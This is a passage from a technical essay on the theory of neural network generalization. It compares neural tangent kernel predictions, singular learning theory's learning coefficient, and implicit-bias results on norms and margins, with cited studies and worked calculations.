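|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Pooling improves accuracy at every depth for both the kernels and the trained networks. Without pooling, the kernels predict the effect of depth poorly. The 21-layer network is the most accurate of the trained networks without pooling, but its kernel is the least accurate of the corresponding kernels. Of the 45 pairs among these ten architectures, the kernels rank 34 in the same order as the trained networks. Kernels fitted to only 2,000 images rank 36 correctly (own calculation from the unrounded accuracies). Arora and colleagues suggested using such small kernels to choose architectures with little computation.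 The count supports this for large differences like pooling, but much less for finer choices.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compares convolutional and fully connected kernels. With the same image preprocessing, the NTK reached 59.7% accuracy for a fully connected network, 69.8% for a convolutional network without pooling and 83.2% for one with pooling. Data augmentation raised these figures to 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7%. The pooled kernel therefore leads the fully connected one by 22 to 24 points, compared with the 33 points between Inception and the fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different architectures, but a fixed kernel reproduces the order and much of the gap.

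In the infinite-width limit, sharing weights by using the same filter at every position doesn't change a network's predictions unless the network also pools. Weight sharing therefore can't explain the ten-point advantage of the convolutional kernel without pooling, and the restriction to small local filters is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues found that finite networks can benefit from weight sharing, but only far from the kernel regime. When they shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

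Later kernels did better. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) reached 89% on CIFAR-10, matching AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, by adding local pooling and mirror-image copies of the training images. That result used the related kernel for networks in which only the last layer trains. Lee and colleagues found that this kernel usually beat the NTK, which counts against the idea that the NTK captures the benefit of training all the layers. They also list a kernel that reached 89.8%, but it corresponds to no finite network and its designers tuned it on the test images.

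All these results date from 2019 and 2020, and they took a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues typically needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one kernel with pooling for all of CIFAR-10. In their 2026 review, Huang and Deng say research has shifted from lazy training towards theories of how features change. They add that whether there is a sharp transition between the lazy and rich regimes depends on the model. The fixed kernel remains useful as a case that theorists can solve, and as a baseline for measuring what feature learning contributes.

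### Where a fixed kernel fails

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how far real training departs from the lazy regime. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At various points they stopped ordinary training, froze the kernel at its current value and finished training with that kernel. If the lazy description were accurate, the stopping point would make little difference.

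The network's kernel changed rapidly at first, and within three or four passes through the data it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. A kernel frozen after 15% to 45% of the training time performed as well as the fully trained network. The pattern was similar in other convolutional networks. So a kernel can describe what the network finally learns, but training has to build that kernel from the labels, and it differs from the one that can be computed before training.

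The benefit of leaving the kernel regime varies by architecture. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fully connected kernels beat fully connected networks, even those trained with large learning rates and weight decay. Averaging several networks' predictions closed the gap, so random variation between runs probably caused most of it. But averaged convolutional networks with pooling clearly beat the best kernels. A kernel that changes during training therefore seems to matter most for the architectures that do best on images.

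There are also targets that no fixed kernel can learn efficiently. Suppose the input is a string of 100 random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. The 4,950 possible pairs give 4,950 orthogonal target functions. Kernel regression on n examples always predicts a combination of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_n), which do not depend on the labels. By Bessel's inequality, these n functions can capture at most a fraction n/4,950 of the targets' total power. The squared error averaged over all pairs is therefore at least 1 − n/4,950 for any kernel chosen before the labels are known. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 4,455 examples (own calculation).

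A two-neuron network can represent any of these targets exactly, since x_i x_j = ReLU(x_i + x_j) + ReLU(−x_i − x_j) − 1. A learner that tries all 4,950 such networks needs about 20 examples to find the right one. Each wrong network fits 20 random examples with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the chance that any of them does is below 0.5%. With 20 examples, a fixed kernel has an average error of at least 0.996 (own calculation).

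This argument shows only what a learner can gain by choosing its features after seeing the labels, because trying every pair is not gradient descent. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a related separation for more realistic networks. It constructs a d-dimensional distribution for which the best network with a small weight penalty needs on the order of d examples, while the NTK needs on the order of d².

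Some failures of kernels come from their symmetry. Rotating all the inputs together does not change the kernel of a fully connected network. Simon and colleagues used this to show that such a kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to learn the parity (product) of d signs to within a squared error ε. For 21 signs and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples (own calculation). The result does not apply to kernels without this symmetry, such as convolutional ones.

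### Theories that let the kernel evolve

The equation for df(x)/dt remains valid when the kernel changes, so some recent theories use it with a kernel that evolves along the actual training path.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, compare a training run on all n examples with one that omits a single example. They define Δ as the omitted example's loss in the second run minus its loss in the first, averaged over the choice of example. Under assumptions about how losses vary with n, its expected value closely approximates the expected gap between test and training loss. It obeys

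dΔ/dt = −c(t)Δ + ε(t).

The perturbation ε(t) measures how strongly the one differing example drives the runs apart. It equals the total variance of the gradients across training examples, divided by n − 1. The contraction c(t) measures how fast the n − 1 shared examples bring the runs back together. If both were constant, Δ would level off at ε/c. So a network can move far from its starting weights without a large generalization gap, provided c stays large enough relative to ε.

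They tested the approximation on a fully connected network and a two-class task built from MNIST, with 50,000 training images. They removed 100 images at a time, averaged over 100 runs and trained until the loss reached 0.007. The contraction was mostly positive, and both the contraction and the perturbation declined during training, so a large perturbation early on coincided with strong contraction.

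Solving the equation gives Δ = rᵀGr, where r contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's initial outputs and G is an "effective Gram matrix" built from gradients along the whole run. The gap is small if r lies mainly in directions where G has small eigenvalues. This resembles the alignment between target and eigenfunctions in the fixed-kernel theory. Yang and Chaudhari report that the formula accurately matches the measured gap across several architectures, datasets and sample sizes. Because G is available only after training, the formula is good for diagnosing a finished run but cannot yet be used to choose an architecture in advance.

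Yang and Chaudhari's method can be far more precise than standard bounds. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely orthogonal points. A sample of 20 misses one of them with probability about two in a million (own calculation), and the true generalization gap shrinks at the corresponding rate, 2⁻ⁿ for a sample of size n. The method recovers this rate, while bounds based on weight norms shrink only as 1/√n and bounds based on mutual information as 1/n.

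Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, add up the effect of the changing kernel over a training run. They divide the space of training outputs into a "signal channel", the directions along which training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", the directions along which it did not. They prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on predictions at any test input. For squared loss, they also prove that a linear map computed from the kernels during the run converts the changes in training predictions exactly into the changes in test predictions. Neither result requires the kernel to stay close to its initial value.

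In their experiment, the kernel's distance from the initial kernel peaked at 4.8 times the initial kernel's size and settled at 2.4 times. The changes in test predictions computed from the map had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. In theory the error should be zero, so it presumably comes from finite training steps and numerical approximation.

The exact result about the reservoir doesn't explain why a network that has completely fitted noisy labels still predicts well. The reservoir can protect test predictions only from noise that the network has not fitted, or has barely begun to fit. For squared loss, the matrix that defines the two sets of directions is (n/2)(I − PᵀP), where P is the linear map from the initial training errors to the final ones. If the kernel matrix on the training inputs stays invertible, as it normally does in a network able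 to fit arbitrary labels, training reduces the error at least slightly in every direction, so the reservoir is empty. After training long enough to fit every possible labelling, P is close to zero and all directions count equally as signal (own calculation).

Litman and Guo rely on a different mechanism for noise inside the signal channel. Consistent gradients accumulate in proportion to training time, while random fluctuations between batches largely cancel. They modified the Adam optimizer to update a weight only when its average gradient is large enough relative to the variation between examples. This made grokking happen five times sooner, where grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. The speed-up is evidence that the ratio of consistent to random gradients matters for generalization. But the map from training to test predictions still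 depends on the network's path through training, so the theory can't rank two untrained architectures as a fixed kernel can.

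## Where kernel theory and singular learning theory overlap

Kernel theory and singular learning theory both apply to a network that is linear in its weights. To get one, replace a network by its first-order approximation around the starting weights,

f(x) = f₀(x) + φ(x) · θ,

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output at the starting weights and θ is the change in the weights. The kernel is fixed because φ never changes. The approximation is also an ordinary statistical model with a loss, a prior and a learning coefficient, so one can predict its generalization error in two ways and compare the answers. The case has some practical interest too: in their 2026 overview, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model keeps it close to this linear regime.

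### The learning coefficient of a linearized network

Cullen and colleagues prove that a linearized network has λ = r/2, where r is the rank of the Fisher information matrix. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, this matrix is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over inputs. For other losses, each term in the average is multiplied by a positive factor. The theorem assumes that the linearized model contains the true function and that the prior is positive at the true weights θ*.

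The proof starts from the excess loss near θ*, which is half of (θ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ − θ*), where I is the Fisher matrix. We can rotate the coordinates so that I is diagonal. Then r coordinates have positive curvatures h₁, …, h_r, and moving along the others does not change the predictions. Integrating the prior over these flat coordinates gives a constant. The rest of the marginal likelihood is a Gaussian integral proportional to n^(−r/2), so the free energy contains (r/2) log n.

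In this model, a direction is degenerate only if the predictions don't depend on it. Such a direction contributes 0 to λ, and every other direction contributes ½. No direction contributes an intermediate value, such as the ¼ that the loss w⁴ would give. With squared error, r doesn't depend on the labels either. The last section's example kernel, with 1,010 eigenfunctions, therefore has a λ of 505 for both targets, although its error after 20 examples was 0.012 on one and 1.70 on the other.

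The seven-bit string example suggests that this kind of degeneracy explains little about generalization. If we linearize the 2,001-parameter network and use squared error, the Fisher matrix is an average of 128 rank-one matrices, one per string. Its rank is therefore at most 128 and λ is at most 64, compared with about 1,000 for a regular model with as many weights. But a lookup table with one adjustable entry per string also has λ = 64, and fitting it to 64 strings gives no information about the other 64 (own calculation). The linearized network can do better than the table because its kernel links its predictions for different strings. That advantage depends on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which do not affect λ once the rank is fixed.

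### How many examples λ/n needs

Suppose a linearized network has 1,000 directions with curvatures h_i = 1/i², which are also the eigenvalues of its kernel. The largest curvature is a million times the smallest. Suppose also that the noise variance is 1 and the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1.

After n examples, the posterior variance in direction i is about 1/(nh_i + 1). Averaged over true functions drawn from the prior, the excess error is then

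½ Σ h_i/(nh_i + 1) = D/(2n), where D = Σ nh_i/(nh_i + 1).

D is the effective dimension. A direction counts for almost 1 if its curvature is well above 1/n and almost 0 if its curvature is well below 1/n. The derivation replaces the sample average of φφᵀ with its expected value, which makes little difference here. At n = 10,000, the derivation gives an error of 0.0073, and the last section's kernel formula, extended to include noise and a matching penalty, gives 0.0074. The table below compares the two predictions in nats (own calculation).

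| Examples | Effective dimension D | D/(2n) | λ/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.076 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 147 | 0.0073 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 785 | 0.00039 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000,000 | 968 | 0.000048 | 0.000050 |

At 10,000 examples, λ/n is almost seven times too high, even though there are ten examples per weight. It is still 27% too high at a million examples and 3% too high at ten million. These errors are consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which only concerns the limit of large n. The weakest direction has a curvature of one millionth, so the data barely constrain it until n is well above a million.

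The two predictions also differ in how fast the error falls. From 100 to 10,000 examples, D/(2n) drops about tenfold, roughly as 1/√n, while λ/n drops a hundredfold. If the eigenvalues 1/i² continued forever, as they can in an infinitely wide network, r would be infinite. The λ/n law would then never apply, and the error would keep falling as 1/√n.

At n = 10,000, the free energy expansion is even less accurate than the error formula. The expected excess free energy, ½ Σ log(1 + nh_i), is 149 nats, but the expansion's leading term, λ log n, is 4,605 nats. Adding the constant term, ½ Σ log h_i = −5,912 nats, gives −1,307 nats, which is impossible because the expected excess cannot be negative (own calculation).

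In this example, λ/n becomes accurate only at large n because the curvatures are so widely spread. With 1,000 curvatures all equal to 1, it would already be accurate at a few thousand examples. But kernels on real data typically have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, so a prediction based on λ alone needs some check that n is large enough.

### What a measured learning coefficient counts

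The estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC) has the same dependence on scale. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures h_i, its samples have variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) in direction i, where β softens the posterior and γ is the strength of the pull back towards the solution. The average excess loss is therefore ½ Σ h_i/(nβh_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the expected estimate,

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

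This is an effective dimension divided by two (own calculation). Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) contribute ½ each, and those well below it contribute almost nothing.

In the example with 1,000 directions, the true λ is 500. With n = 10,000 and the standard β = 1/log n, even a perfect sampler would return 206 for γ = 0.01, 25 for γ = 1 and 2.3 for γ = 100 (own calculation). Cullen and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a real network. When they repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained model, changing only the sampler's settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude, with a regular dependence on γ. They advise against exact comparisons with theoretical values and say that the settings must stay constant when comparing estimates.

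Using the same settings for every solution does not always rank them correctly. Suppose one solution has 50 directions of curvature 1 and another has 200 directions of curvature 0.001, so their true coefficients are 25 and 100. At the same n and β, the estimates are 25 and 52 for γ = 1, but 23 and 1 for γ = 100 (own calculation). Because the ranking can reverse in this way, a comparison between architectures should include a range of settings.

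Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, reach a related conclusion about models of text by splitting the distribution of token sequences into patterns, or modes, of different strengths. Under assumptions about how the model's gradients respond to weak modes, they prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold strength. The estimates then describe a simplified version of the data distribution, and β controls how much detail that version includes. They think this also explains why estimates are stable at weights that are not exact minima of the expected loss.

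This insensitivity could be useful for predicting error at a realistic sample size. With β = 1 and γ equal to the prior's inverse variance, the formula gives λ̂ = D/2 = 73, and dividing by n gives the kernel prediction of 0.0073. The standard β gives 0.0025, which is too low by a factor of about three (own calculation). So if measured LLCs track test error across a set of networks, this may be because they approximate an effective dimension, and the correlation is weak evidence for the asymptotic λ/n law.

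*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) defines an effective dimension directly at the trained weights, as the trace of (H⁻¹G)². Here G is the average of φφᵀ at the trained weights, and H is the second-derivative matrix of the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. In a linear model with penalty strength p, a direction with curvature h contributes [h/(h + p)]² to this dimension. With p = 1/n, the example above has a dimension of 78 by this definition.

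A stability theorem covers squared error with fixed inputs and noisy labels. If a single label is replaced with a fresh draw, the mean squared change in the prediction at that label's input is at most 4σ² times the expected dimension divided by n, where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise. Unlike with a fixed kernel, the features can change freely during training. However, H must be positive definite, so the penalty must add curvature in every direction that the data leave flat. The chosen minimum must also respond to the labels in a regular way.

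### What a linear approximation misses

The two-weight network y = w₁w₂x, with a true output of zero, is the simplest case in which linearization fails. At the solution (1, 0), the gradient is (0, x), so the Fisher matrix has rank r = 1 and r/2 gives the correct λ of ½. At (0, 0), the gradient vanishes, so the linearized model cannot change its output and r/2 is zero, but the actual loss, w₁²w₂², has λ = ½ and m = 2 (own calculation).

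In general, if the expected loss has r curved directions at a solution, a change of coordinates turns it into a sum of r squares plus a function g of the remaining coordinates. The marginal likelihood then factors into two integrals, so λ = r/2 + λ_g, where λ_g is the learning coefficient of g (own calculation). If g is zero, λ_g is zero and linearizing at the solution leaves λ unchanged. Otherwise λ_g is positive and depends on fourth-order and higher terms.

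A linearized network also has only one set of features. All its best solutions lie in a single flat set and have the same λ, so none is more degenerate than another. In the full network, φ depends on the weights, so solutions can have different features and different learning coefficients, and the posterior can favor some over others. In the last section's task of learning a product of two signs, for example, a Bayesian learner with a nonlinear network can concentrate its posterior on weights that compute the product of the relevant pair. Singular learning theory can describe this concentration, but predicting how many examples it requires still involves calculating the losses, learning coefficients and constants.

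### Murfet's assessment of kernel theory

In a 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet compared kernel theory with singular learning theory, though he stressed that he was not an expert on kernels. He praised the study of very wide networks at initialization, especially the "mu parametrization", a rule for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width that lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. He thought it was probably the main success of deep learning theory so far. He did not believe claims about training beyond the initial phase unless theorists add corrections for finite width. Even with those corrections, he thought it was overselling to say this work matched singular learning theory in rigour and depth.

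Murfet's doubt about later training fits the early kernel changes that Fort and colleagues measured. The mu parametrization is an odd example of fixed kernels succeeding, though, because it is designed to keep features changing as width grows. His suspicion that kernel-style results were more qualitative than quantitative seems wrong for the fixed-kernel regime, where the theory predicts whole error curves and, in the calculation above, does better than λ/n at most sample sizes.

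Filan asked how singular learning theory would account for the size of the starting weights, which can decide whether training is lazy or rich. Murfet had not considered the question. He guessed that the effect would enter through the constant term of the free energy, where the prior appears, and said that this term was not negligible in his small experiments. In the linear example, this term is larger than the λ log n term. Murfet expects the two theories to fit together eventually and pointed to work by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson as a step in that direction.

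### A criterion for models that fit the data perfectly

Statisticians often compare models with the Bayesian information criterion, which approximates the free energy using a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters. Singular versions use a penalty of λ log n instead. Both approximations require n to be large for a fixed model. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement and covers models with more parameters than training labels.

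They let the noise in the model go to zero, so that the posterior concentrates on the set of weights that fit every label exactly. They then sharpen the prior until it picks out the most probable of these weights, θ*. To make the calculation possible, they show that a model with d weights and N < d training labels has the same marginal likelihood as a second model whose N parameters are the outputs at the training inputs. Standard approximations work for the second model. The resulting criterion, for which lower is better, is

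IIC = log log[π(θ₀)/π(θ*)] + (1/N) log det J + (1/N) log C − log N.

Here π is the prior density and θ₀ is its peak. The first term is small if there is a perfect fit near that peak. J is the neural tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs at θ*. The second term measures how sharply the loss rises around θ*. C compares the curvature of the log prior along the set of perfect fits with its curvature at θ₀.

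The tangent kernel appears inside a free energy, as it does in the linearized network, but here it is computed at the trained weights. A small determinant alone does not indicate good generalization, because the kernel and prior terms can offset each other. In linear regression, for example, doubling all the features raises the kernel term by 2 log 2 and lowers the prior term by the same amount (own calculation).

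In a test limited to a linear model, regression with random features, Hodgkinson and colleagues applied the criterion to samples of 1,000 MNIST images. The test error showed double descent: as features were added, it fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and fell again. The ordinary criterion followed this curve below the threshold, and the new one followed it above.

The criterion also excludes the most singular solutions, because J must be invertible on the set of perfect fits. For example, with the single training example x = 1, y = 0, the perfect fits of the model y = w₁w₂x form a cross. A Gaussian prior centred on zero selects the centre of the cross, where J = 0 and the criterion is undefined (own calculation). The derivation also doesn't cover classification with the usual cross-entropy loss.

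A follow-up by Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, turns the criterion into an upper bound on expected test loss. The prior in this bound can represent whatever preference the architecture, starting weights and optimizer create among perfect fits. But calculating the bound requires knowing that preference, and the proof reintroduces a large-n limit.

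### When data and weights grow together

In another group of Bayesian theories, the network and the dataset grow together. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, study fully connected networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension d, with n = αd² examples for a fixed α. The number of weights is also proportional to d², so the ratio of examples to weights stays constant. They argue that large language models are in a similar regime because compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

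The λ/n law relies on λ/n being small, but in this limit, where n = αd², the ratio does not shrink as the network grows. A two-layer network of width d/2 has about d²/2 weights. If the data determine all of them at a solution, λ is about d²/4, so λ/n is about 1/(4α) (own calculation). Barbier and colleagues instead calculate the error as a function of α. They use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, and assume that another random network of the same architecture generates the labels.

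For two-layer networks with common activations, learning has two phases. At small α, the best learner finds a quadratic approximation to the target and already beats kernel regression, but it does not identify individual hidden neurons. Above a critical α, its neurons begin to align with the target's, starting with those with the largest output weights. In deeper networks, layers near the input align first. These transitions resemble the jumps between regions that singular learning theory describes, and here the theory gives the sample size at which they happen. An earlier paper on the two-layer case, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), suggests a possible connection with grokking.

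Barbier and colleagues checked the predictions on networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, which have 11,325 weights. An optimal Bayesian learner beat a model with fixed random features and about three times as many parameters. The result depends on the number of examples, n, growing with the number of weights. Ariosto's *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lets n grow only in proportion to the width, which leaves far fewer examples per weight. According to Barbier and colleagues, fully connected networks in that regime are equivalent to well-regularized kernels, although convolutional networks may learn more informative features.

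Practical training may also fail to reach the optimal error. Barbier and colleagues argue that for many targets the time needed to align the neurons grows exponentially with the input dimension. When the target's output weights were discrete, the algorithms they tested, including Adam, stayed in solutions without alignment, even where the Bayesian optimum was better.

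## Which solution gradient descent selects: norms and margins

Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent ends at a particular one. For simple models, theorists can prove which one. It is usually the solution with the smallest norm, a measure of the size of the weights. Which norm gradient descent minimizes depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer.

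### The closest solution in linear regression

In linear regression the prediction is w·x, and the gradient of the squared loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can change w only by a vector in the span of those inputs. Exactly one perfect fit differs from the starting point by such a vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem it is the perfect fit closest to the starting point. If w starts at zero, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length). Kernel regression with k(x, x′) = x·x′ makes the same predictions.

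If a linear model has a single training example with features (2, 1) and target 5, any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (2, 1), which has length 2.24. The weights (2.5, 0) also fit, without using the second feature. Their length is greater, at 2.5, but their ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is smaller, at 2.5 compared with 3 (own calculation). If the second feature is irrelevant, gradient descent has reached the worse solution.

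### The widest margin between two classes

Classification needs a different argument. With labels y of +1 and −1, the usual logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If some w classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up moves the loss towards zero, but no finite w makes the loss exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the size of the weights forever, and only their direction affects the classification.

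Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y_i ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every training example, and ρ grows no faster than log log t. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction: it puts the dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest training points. The starting weights make no difference to this limit.

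This happens because of the tail of the loss, where an example with margin y w·x contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly exp(−y w·x). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, so the direction of w approaches a positive combination of those examples alone. The maximum-margin vector satisfies the same condition. The argument needs a loss with a light enough tail, and Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result fails for losses with heavier tails.

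Gradient descent converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The distance to that direction typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. Between a thousand and a million steps, the loss drops a thousandfold but the distance only halves (own calculation). Soudry and colleagues think this slow convergence helps explain why training can keep improving test accuracy long after the training error reaches zero. Vardi cites a later result that gradient descent reaches a good margin on most of the examples much earlier.

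For linear classifiers, margin maximization explains generalization. Classical bounds guarantee low test error if the margin is large relative to the size of the inputs. Gradient descent finds the largest possible margin, but how large that is depends on the data.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the normalized margin of such networks,

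min over i of y_i f(x_i; θ) / ‖θ‖^L.

Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem "minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for all i". KKT points satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, just as points with zero gradient do for an unconstrained one. The theorem covers gradient flow on ReLU networks, but it covers gradient descent with discrete steps only on smoother networks.

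A KKT point does not always have the largest margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) showed that it may not be a local optimum either, even in a two-layer fully connected ReLU network.

Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST. After 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before this, so the network people use can be far from the limit the theorem describes.

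They also show that the limiting weights are the maximum-margin solution for a linear classifier whose features are the network's gradients at those weights. The network therefore ends up as a kernel classifier, but its tangent kernel depends on training, so the result can't be used to predict the error before training.

The theorem also applies to random labels, so a homogeneous network's smoothed margin rises once it has fitted them too. Explaining generalization therefore requires showing that real labels allow a much larger margin than random ones, and that the difference is large enough for a bound to give a useful figure. Vardi says it is still unclear how tight the known margin bounds for networks are.

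### Two architectures with the same functions

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two linear networks that can express the same functions but learn different ones. Both take D inputs, give one output β·x, and can produce any β. One is fully connected. The other has convolutional layers, whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around at its ends, followed by a fully connected output layer.

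On separable data, the fully connected network converges to the maximum ℓ2 margin separator at any depth. The two-layer convolutional network converges to the separator with the smallest Σ|β̂_k|, where the β̂_k are the Fourier coefficients of β, so it tends to use few frequencies. With L layers, the penalty becomes the ℓ_{2/L} quasi-norm of the coefficients, which favours sparsity more strongly as L grows. For L above two, however, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the minimization problem. The proofs assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

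The penalties differ because the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given β depends on the architecture. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so in the two-layer convolutional network each β̂_k is a product of one coefficient from each layer. If two factors have a product of size |β̂_k|, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2|β̂_k|. Adding these over all k gives twice the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. In the fully connected network, the smallest sum depends only on the ℓ2 norm of β.

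This example uses D = 1,024 and two vectors of length 1, a spike at one position and a sine wave that completes a whole number of cycles across the input. The penalty in the fully connected network is the same for both. In the two-layer convolutional network, the ℓ1 norm is 32 for the spike and 1.41 for the wave. With three layers, the corresponding figures are 1,024 and 2 (own calculation).

Suppose every training input of class +1 is the sum of this spike and this wave, and class −1 has the signs reversed. The fully connected network weights the two features equally, while the two-layer convolutional network uses only the wave's frequency. If the spike's sign later reverses but the wave still predicts the label, the convolutional network is right every time and the fully connected network gives a score of zero. If the wave reverses instead, the convolutional network is wrong every time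 (own calculation). The convolutional network's advantage depends entirely on whether the true rule uses few frequencies.

Weight sharing accounts for the whole difference, because a full-width filter without sharing is just a fully connected layer. Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem therefore shows one way that sharing without pooling can matter outside the infinite-width kernel limit, even though it has no effect in that limit.

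This may not explain much about image networks, whose filters are usually small. In experiments reported in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021), filters covering a whole 28 × 28 image gave a classifier with very few frequencies, 3 × 3 filters gave only slight sparsity, and 1 × 1 filters gave none.

### One model under three theories

A diagonal linear network is a linear model that predicts β·x, with β parametrized as β_i = u_i² − v_i². It can express every linear function, and it is simple enough to analyze explicitly with kernel theory, implicit-bias theory and singular learning theory.

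Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out which solution gradient flow selects under squared loss when every u_i and v_i starts at the same value α. Each u_i changes at a rate proportional to its own size, and so does each v_i, in the opposite direction. The product u_i v_i therefore stays at α², and

β_i = 2α² sinh(z_i),

where the vector z is a combination of the training inputs. If α is large, fitting the data needs only small values of z. Then sinh(z) ≈ z, so β is also a combination of the training inputs and gradient flow finds the smallest ℓ2 norm. If α is small, the z_i must be large, and sinh grows exponentially, so the coefficients with the largest z_i outgrow the others. In the limit α → 0, the result has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

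For the single example with features (2, 1) and target 5, the formula gives the following (own calculation).

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.016 | 2.51 |

Reaching the ℓ1 limit can require extremely small starting weights. If the features are (1.1, 1) and the target is 1.1, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), but reducing β₂ to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹ (own calculation). Woodworth and colleagues proved that an α polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to approximately reach the ℓ2 solution, while the ℓ1 solution can require an exponentially small α. Zero is also a saddle point of the loss, so tiny starting weights slow training.

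The choice of norm greatly affects how many examples the network needs. Suppose the inputs have d = 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target has r = 10 non-zero coefficients. According to Woodworth and colleagues, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. Here r log d is about 69 and d is 1,000, though these are only orders of magnitude.

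For noiseless labels, one can be more precise (own calculation). The smallest ℓ2 solution is the projection of the target onto a random n-dimensional subspace, so its expected squared error is a fraction 1 − n/d of the target's power. The kernel error formula gives the same result, because all the eigenvalues are equal. With 100 examples the error is still 90%, and reducing it to 10% takes 900. For the smallest ℓ1 solution, standard theory puts the threshold for exact recovery at the minimum over τ of

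r(1 + τ²) + (d − r) · E[max(|g| − τ, 0)²],

where g is a standard Gaussian. The minimum is about 61, at τ ≈ 1.94. So a little over 61 examples are usually enough with very small starting weights, compared with 1,000 for exact recovery with large ones.

The learning coefficient λ does not reflect this difference. With noise of variance 1, the excess loss is ½ Σ (u_i² − v_i² − β*_i)², where β* is the target. If β*_i is not zero, the solutions for that coordinate form a smooth curve, so the coordinate contributes ½ to λ and has multiplicity m = 1. If β*_i is zero, the term factors into ½(u_i − v_i)²(u_i + v_i)², and its solutions form a cross, as they did for the earlier loss w₁²w₂². The coordinate still contributes ½ to λ, but has m = 2. When terms in separate variables are summed, their values of λ add, as do their values of m − 1. Therefore λ = d/2 = 500 for every target, while m is 991 for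 the sparse target and 1 for a target with no zeros (own calculation).

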